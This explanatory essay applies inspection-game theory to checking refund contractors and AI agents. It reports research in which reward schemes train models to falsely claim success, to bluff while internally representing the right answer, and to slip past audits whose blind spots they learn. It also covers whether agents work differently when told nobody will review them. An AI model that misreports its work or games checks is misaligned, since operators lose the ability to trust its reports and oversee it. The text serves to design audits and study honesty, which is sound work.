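Suppose the company pays an outside contractor to issue its 2,500 monthly refunds by hand. Each refund takes $6 worth of the contractor's time. A contractor who only claims to have issued it saves the $6, but pays a $60 penalty if a check finds out. A check costs the company $15, never errs and averts the $200 loss. Compared with honest work that nobody checks, each refund has these payoffs:

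| | Contractor issues the refund | Contractor claims falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Company checks | Company −$15, contractor $0 | Company −$15, contractor −$54 |
| Company doesn't check | Company $0, contractor $0 | Company −$200, contractor +$6 |

No cell of the table is stable. If the company always checks, the contractor does the work, and the company would save money by stopping. Once it stops, the contractor has a reason to cheat, and the company wants to check again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side acts at random, at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. If the company checks a share x of the refunds, the contractor gains nothing from cheating when:

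6(1 − x) − 54x = 0, so x = 10%

If a share q of the claims is false, the company gains nothing by checking more or less when:

200q = 15, so q = 7.5%

This is the break-even rate from Deming's rule. In equilibrium the company loses an average of $15 per refund, or $37,500 a month, the same as if it checked every refund.

A larger penalty doesn't reduce cheating in this equilibrium. Doubling it to $120 halves the checking rate to 5%, but 7.5% of claims are still false, because the share of false claims depends only on the company's own costs. Reducing the cost of a check to $7.50 lowers that share to 3.75%.

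### Announcing a checking rate

The company does much better if it announces a rate in advance and keeps to it, which game theorists call inspector leadership. Suppose it promises to check a random 11% of refunds. A false claim saves the contractor $6 but costs $6.60 in expected penalties, so a contractor who cares only about money does the work. The company pays for 275 checks, or $4,125 a month instead of $37,500. A larger penalty does help here. With a $120 penalty, the company could promise to check 5.5% and pay half as much.

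The company may find it hard to keep its promise to check. If the contractor is honest, the checks find nothing, and a manager will eventually ask why the company spends $4,125 a month on them. If the contractor expects the company to then drop the checks, announcing them has no effect. The company can make the promise more credible by writing the checking rate into the contract and paying an outsider to draw the sample.

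False alarms raise the rate that the company needs. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, find that announcing the procedure can still lead to compliance, under reasonable assumptions, when an inspector may wrongly accuse someone. But an honest contractor now pays some penalties too, so cheating costs less by comparison. Deterrence requires:

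x > gain from cheating / (penalty × (sensitivity + specificity − 1))

If the company used the language model from earlier, which catches 70% of false refunds and passes 98% of true ones, it would have to check at least 14.7% of refunds. At that rate an honest contractor would lose about 18 cents per refund to false alarms. The company could avoid this by having a person confirm each flag before it collects the penalty.

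The checking rate needed to deter cheating also depends on what the contractor would gain from it, whereas the earlier plans set rates by what the company could lose. If faking a $20 record update saves the contractor $6 of work, the company has to check a tenth of these updates to deter it, far more than it would check if it sampled by dollar value.

### Inspections that the other side can count

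The timing of inspections matters when the inspector can make only a few and the other side can see them. The mathematician Melvin Dresher analysed this case, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends the analysis to repeated violations with different rewards.

Suppose an inspector can visit on one of two days. The contractor can cheat once, and gains 1 if the inspector is absent or loses 1 if the inspector is there. Tossing a coin to choose the day is a mistake, because the contractor can behave on the first day and see whether the inspector comes. If the inspector comes, which happens half the time, the contractor cheats safely on the second day. If not, the contractor knows the visit is still to come and behaves again. This strategy gains the contractor 1/2 on average.

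Let the inspector visit on the first day with probability p instead. Waiting now gains p on average, and cheating at once gains (1 − p) − p. The inspector does best by making these equal, which gives p = 1/3 and holds the contractor's average gain to 1/3. In general, with n days and m visits left, and a penalty equal to the gain, the chance of a visit today should be:

s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σ (i = 0 to m) C(n, i)

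With two visits left in five days, the inspector should visit on the first day with probability 5/16, or 31%, rather than the 40% an even spread would give. The inspector holds visits back because an unused visit still deters. Von Stengel proves that the best rate doesn't depend on how many violations the other side plans or has already got away with, which helps because the inspector can't know either number.

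Agents or contractors may behave differently if they can tell that the week's checks have been used up. A company avoids this problem by drawing its sample after the batch closes, because nobody can tell during the work whether any checks are left.

### Field trials with people

Field experiments partly support the theory's assumption that people weigh gains against penalties. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken studied road building in just over 600 Indonesian villages. In randomly chosen villages, the chance of a government audit rose from 4% to 100%, and villagers knew this before construction began. Engineers dug into the finished roads to estimate what the materials had cost, and Olken compared their estimates with the reported spending. Audits cut the share of reported spending that was missing by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28%. Most of the losses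 therefore continued even when an audit was certain, probably because an audit did not guarantee punishment. Officials in audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to relatives, so some of the corruption may have shifted to forms the auditors weren't checking.

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven and colleagues (2011) worked with the Danish tax authority to study more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to a random selection from both halves. The earlier audits and the letters both raised the income that people reported themselves. Neither affected income that employers or banks also reported to the authority, where evasion was already close to zero. For a company, the payment processor's record is the equivalent of a bank's report, and comparing every refund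 claim with it may reduce false claims more than a threat to check.

The checkers respond to incentives too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo and colleagues (2013) took a random group of plants, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then cut their pollution. By the same reasoning, the team that runs the refund agents shouldn't choose their checkers.

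### What a penalty means for a model

An AI model doesn't pay fines. The nearest equivalent is a low reward in training, where the model learns to repeat whatever scores well. Suppose that an honest report of failure earns 0, a false claim of success earns 1 if no check catches it, and the developer checks 5% of claims with a sensitivity of 80%. A check then catches 4% of false claims. With a penalty of P, a false claim earns on average:

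0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × P

This is negative only if P is more than 24. If a developer only withholds the reward from false claims it catches, P is 0, and training will strongly favour lying about failures.

The penalty has to be so large because the developer rewards every unchecked claim as a success. If it trained only on checked claims, a false claim would earn a reward of 1 in the 20% of cases where the check misses it and lose P in the other 80%, so any penalty above 0.25 would be enough. However, the developer would then learn from only one claim in 20.

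A rare, large penalty may also fail because of how agents are trained. Many developers use GRPO, a training method that samples a group of answers to the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group of eight contains four false claims and four honest admissions. About 85% of the time, no check catches any of the four false claims, and training reinforces them all. In the other groups, the penalty strongly discourages false claims, and at P = 24 the two effects would balance. But the standard version of GRPO also divides each score by the spread of scores in the group. A large penalty widens the spread, which cancels most of the penalty's effect. In this example, the checks would remove only about a fifth of the push towards false claims, and no penalty, however large, would remove much more.

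### Rewarding honest admissions

The developer can also reward the model for admitting failure. If an admission earns 0.5, the penalty needs to exceed only 11.5. If an admission earned 0.96, no penalty would be needed, but the model would have little reason to attempt hard tasks. A model that succeeds at 40% of them would earn 0.98 on average by trying and reporting honestly, compared with 0.96 for giving up at once.

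These rewards also determine how sure the agent should be before it claims success. With a reward of 0.5 for an admission and a penalty of 24, claiming success has a higher expected reward than an admission whenever the work is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold is much too low for refunds. If an admission costs the company a $15 check and a false claim costs $200, the agent should claim success only when it is at least 92.5% sure. A penalty of about 166 would raise the threshold to that level.

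Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this kind of trade-off on small models. In one task, a model had to say whether a short program was correct. It earned b for answering "correct", which nobody checked. It earned r for answering "buggy" only if it supplied an input that made the program fail. On a buggy program, answering "correct" was therefore a bluff that always paid. If the model's evidence holds up in a share p of its attempts, honesty should survive when:

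p × r / b > 1

One of the coding models had a p of 73.5%, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct". Across seven combinations of models and tasks, no run that started above the threshold ended in habitual bluffing, though in some runs the model bluffed more for a while before recovering.

Most runs below the threshold collapsed, but some recovered when the checks were real. At a ratio of 0.95 on a logic task, all four runs with a real checker fell towards bluffing and then recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty. Four other runs rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start, and all four collapsed. A real checker rewards a model for finding better evidence, so p rises during training, whereas a random bonus gives the model no reason to improve. This supports rewarding an agent for admitting failure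 when it provides evidence, such as the payment processor's rejection code.

Rewarding honesty too much also did harm. When the ratio reached 3, both coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy. An agent trained with such a high ratio might report failure on refunds it had issued. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a large reward for honesty and cutting it once the model's evidence has improved. On a harder version of the logic task, three runs trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio where training from scratch reduced honesty to between 4% and 15%.

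In one of the models that had collapsed into bluffing, a simple readout of its internal activity still revealed the right answer. The model had learned to misreport an answer it still represented, so these bluffs are hard to describe as honest errors.

### Rewards that say nothing about honesty

Bottman and Oblomkov's tests rewarded bluffing. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied training in which false claims were neither rewarded nor penalised. They trained models to reach a target number by combining four other numbers. A program checked every answer, and only correct answers received a reward. The main model had already learned from examples to admit failure.

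Feng and colleagues repeated the same training 20 times. The share of problems solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Half of the runs ended with a higher admission rate than the starting model and half with a lower one, and the average hardly changed. So training on results alone left this model's honesty to chance rather than teaching it to lie. When the researchers restarted training ten times from one saved midpoint and changed only the random numbers, the final admission rate ranged from 11% to 88%.

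Across 19 runs with a larger model, false claims of success made up between 2% and 59% of failures. For an agent that fails a tenth of its tasks, that is a false-completion rate of 0.2% to 6%. An operator therefore can't infer from similar benchmark scores that a new release is as honest as the last one, even if the developer used the same recipe. Smaller experiments with two other model families showed much less variation, and nobody knows how much there is in commercial models.

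Rewarding the model directly for admitting failure worked in the researchers' coding experiments, but only while the model still sometimes admitted failure, because training can't reinforce an answer that the model never gives. The researchers also tried penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on the problems it failed. In the larger model, this cut false claims of success from 27% to 14% of failures and silence about failures from 21% to 2%. In the smaller model, admissions became more consistent but not more common, and the model solved fewer problems.

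### Agents that expect a review

Once a model is in use, checking its work can change its behaviour through reward only if the developer trains it on the results. Until then, the model can respond only to what it reads, such as a line in its instructions about who will review the work. It might respond to such a line because graders scored its work during training. Smyth and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that training can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, sometimes making them less honest.

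*Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (Du, November 2026) tested the effect of such a line directly. Du gave Anthropic's coding agent the same tasks with different statements about what would happen to its code. The study followed widely read posts accusing Claude models of sabotaging AI research. In one task, the agent had to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. A result passed if it ran, gave the right answers on new inputs and was faster than the original.

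In the first experiment, 92% of results passed when the instructions said nothing extra, and 69% passed when they said that the code would train a new model and that no human would review it. In a rerun on 36 other programs, the pass rate fell by only 7%, with a 95% interval from a 25% fall to an 11% rise, according to the passage quoted in a Japanese news report, らぼまる's *Claude Code、タスク指示文の影響を予備検証* (2026). The larger drop in the first experiment therefore may not mean that agents work carelessly when they expect no review.

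Du later added a version in which a named staff engineer would review every line. Zafar (2026), in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*, summarises the enlarged study of 855 sessions. With an hour for each task, about nine in ten results passed, whatever the agent was told about review. The agent took 25% longer when told that nobody would review its code. This may explain the first result, because the original limit was 20 minutes and slower sessions were more likely to run out of time. Du thinks the extra work doesn't look like deliberate underperformance, which would more naturally mean doing less. In a second task, fixing a bug in a training script, the agent succeeded in all 162 sessions, so the task was too easy to show any difference.

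The study gives no good evidence that the prospect of review improved the agent's work. It also didn't measure honesty. As Zafar points out, the scoring ignored what the agent said about its work, so making more false claims when it expected no review wouldn't have changed its score. The closest evidence on whether agents do this is still Advani's inconclusive result from the telecom tasks, where customers could see the outcome themselves.

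A company can run the missing experiment. It would truthfully tell a random half of its agents that a person may check their claims, say nothing to the rest, and check both halves in the same way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-completion rates of 4% and 2%, it would need about 1,140 checks in each half, which would cost about $34,000 in total at $15 per check. If the claims are about refunds, a program could check them against the payment records for very little money.

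### Which guarantees still hold

Some of the earlier results, including the upper bound from a clean random sample, hold even if an agent is trying to get false claims through. Suppose an agent deliberately chooses which 87 of the month's 9,000 record updates to fake. If the company draws 300 updates at random after the claims are final, and nobody could have predicted the draw, the chance of missing all 87 is about 5%. The chance would be the same if the 87 had failed by accident, because the randomness comes from the draw. The bound does require that nobody can alter the saved evidence and that the check recognises faked updates.

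A forecast of the rate of false success claims may be wrong because an agent's behaviour may change with its expectations about being checked. Announcing a new audit, or leaking a plan to cancel one, could change the rate even if the model and its tools stay the same.

Relaxing checks after good behaviour is riskier still, because the checks may be what produced the good behaviour. The contractor who faces an 11% checking rate has a clean record. If the company rewards that record by cutting the rate to 5%, each false claim gains the contractor $3 on average. The company saves $2,250 a month on checks but could lose up to $475,000 on refunds. Dodge's continuous plan has a similar weakness, which is why its worst-case limit is so much higher than its limit for a steady failure rate. A company that suspects this kind of response should keep its minimum rate of random checks fixed regardless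 of the record, and shouldn't reveal which stage of checking is in force.

A check's sensitivity can also change, because an agent that learns what the check looks for may fail in other ways. This can happen without any intention to conceal, if somebody uses the check's results for training.

### Training on audit results

Suppose 100 refund claims a month are false. The processor rejected the payment in 80 of them, which the check always catches, and the agent misread the refund policy in the other 20, which the check always misses. The check's sensitivity is therefore 80%. The company finds 80 false claims, divides by 0.8 and correctly estimates a total of 100.

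The developer then trains the agent on these results, and nine-tenths of the false claims about rejected payments disappear. The misreadings never appeared in the results, so training leaves them alone:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that the check can catch | 80 | 8 |
| False claims that it can't catch | 20 | 20 |
| True total | 100 | 28 |
| Actual sensitivity | 80% | 29% |
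| Estimated total, assuming 80% | 100 | 10 |

The agent has improved by 72%, but the company thinks it has improved by 90%, and its estimate is now only about a third of the true number. The upper bound is also too low. After 300 clean checks, it would be 1.2% at a sensitivity of 80% but 3.5% at 29%. The outcome is worse if training rewards claims that pass the check, since the agent may then learn to misread policies more often or to produce records that merely look right.

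Rewriting an agent's instructions after every audit has a milder version of this effect. Each revision fixes the failures reviewers found, so a growing share of the remaining failures are ones they can't see.

Keeping some of the results from the developer solves only part of the problem. If the company makes 600 checks and holds back 200, the agent can't learn those 200 cases, but it can still learn which kinds of false claims the check misses, because the same check produced both sets. The held-back claims need a different kind of check, such as a person who reads the original request and the policy, and nobody should train on the answers. Measuring with 200 claims instead of 600 is less precise. The 95% interval is 1.7% to 7.7% for 8 false claims in 200, compared with 2.6% to 5.9% for 24 in 600. After each round of training, the company also has to measure the ordinary check's sensitivity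 again, using failures from the new version of the agent.

### Rare but serious failures

Random checks are weakest against an agent that is almost always honest. Suppose one false completion a month is serious, for instance a migration that has destroyed a client's data, and that nothing marks it out beforehand. If the company checks 3% of all claims, it has a 97% chance of missing the serious one each month. The chance of missing every one for n months is 0.97^n, which falls to one half when:

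n = ln(0.5) / ln(0.97) = 22.8

So it takes about 23 months to have an even chance of catching a single case. If the check has a sensitivity of 80%, it takes 29. More checking helps, but it is expensive when the company spreads it over all 12,000 claims:

| Sampling rate | Monthly cost | Months to a 50% chance of catching one | Months to a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $5,400 | 23 | 99 |
| 10% | $18,000 | 7 | 29 |
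| 30% | $54,000 | 2 | 9 |

Checking 3% of claims is also too little to deter cheating unless the penalty is more than 32 times what the cheat stands to gain. A contractor who could make $10,000 from one false claim would have to face a penalty of over $323,000, which few could pay. In training, a failure this rare may never appear among the checked examples, so the model may never be penalized.

The company should work out in advance where a serious failure could happen. If only 40 claims a month involve deleting or overwriting a client's data, checking all of them costs $600 a month and, if the check is accurate, catches any such failure in the month it occurs. Where a check would come too late, the company can require approval before the deletion, or keep the old copy until somebody confirms that the new one works. If a serious failure turns up in the 3% sample, there are probably others,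 so the company should check every similar claim it still has records for.
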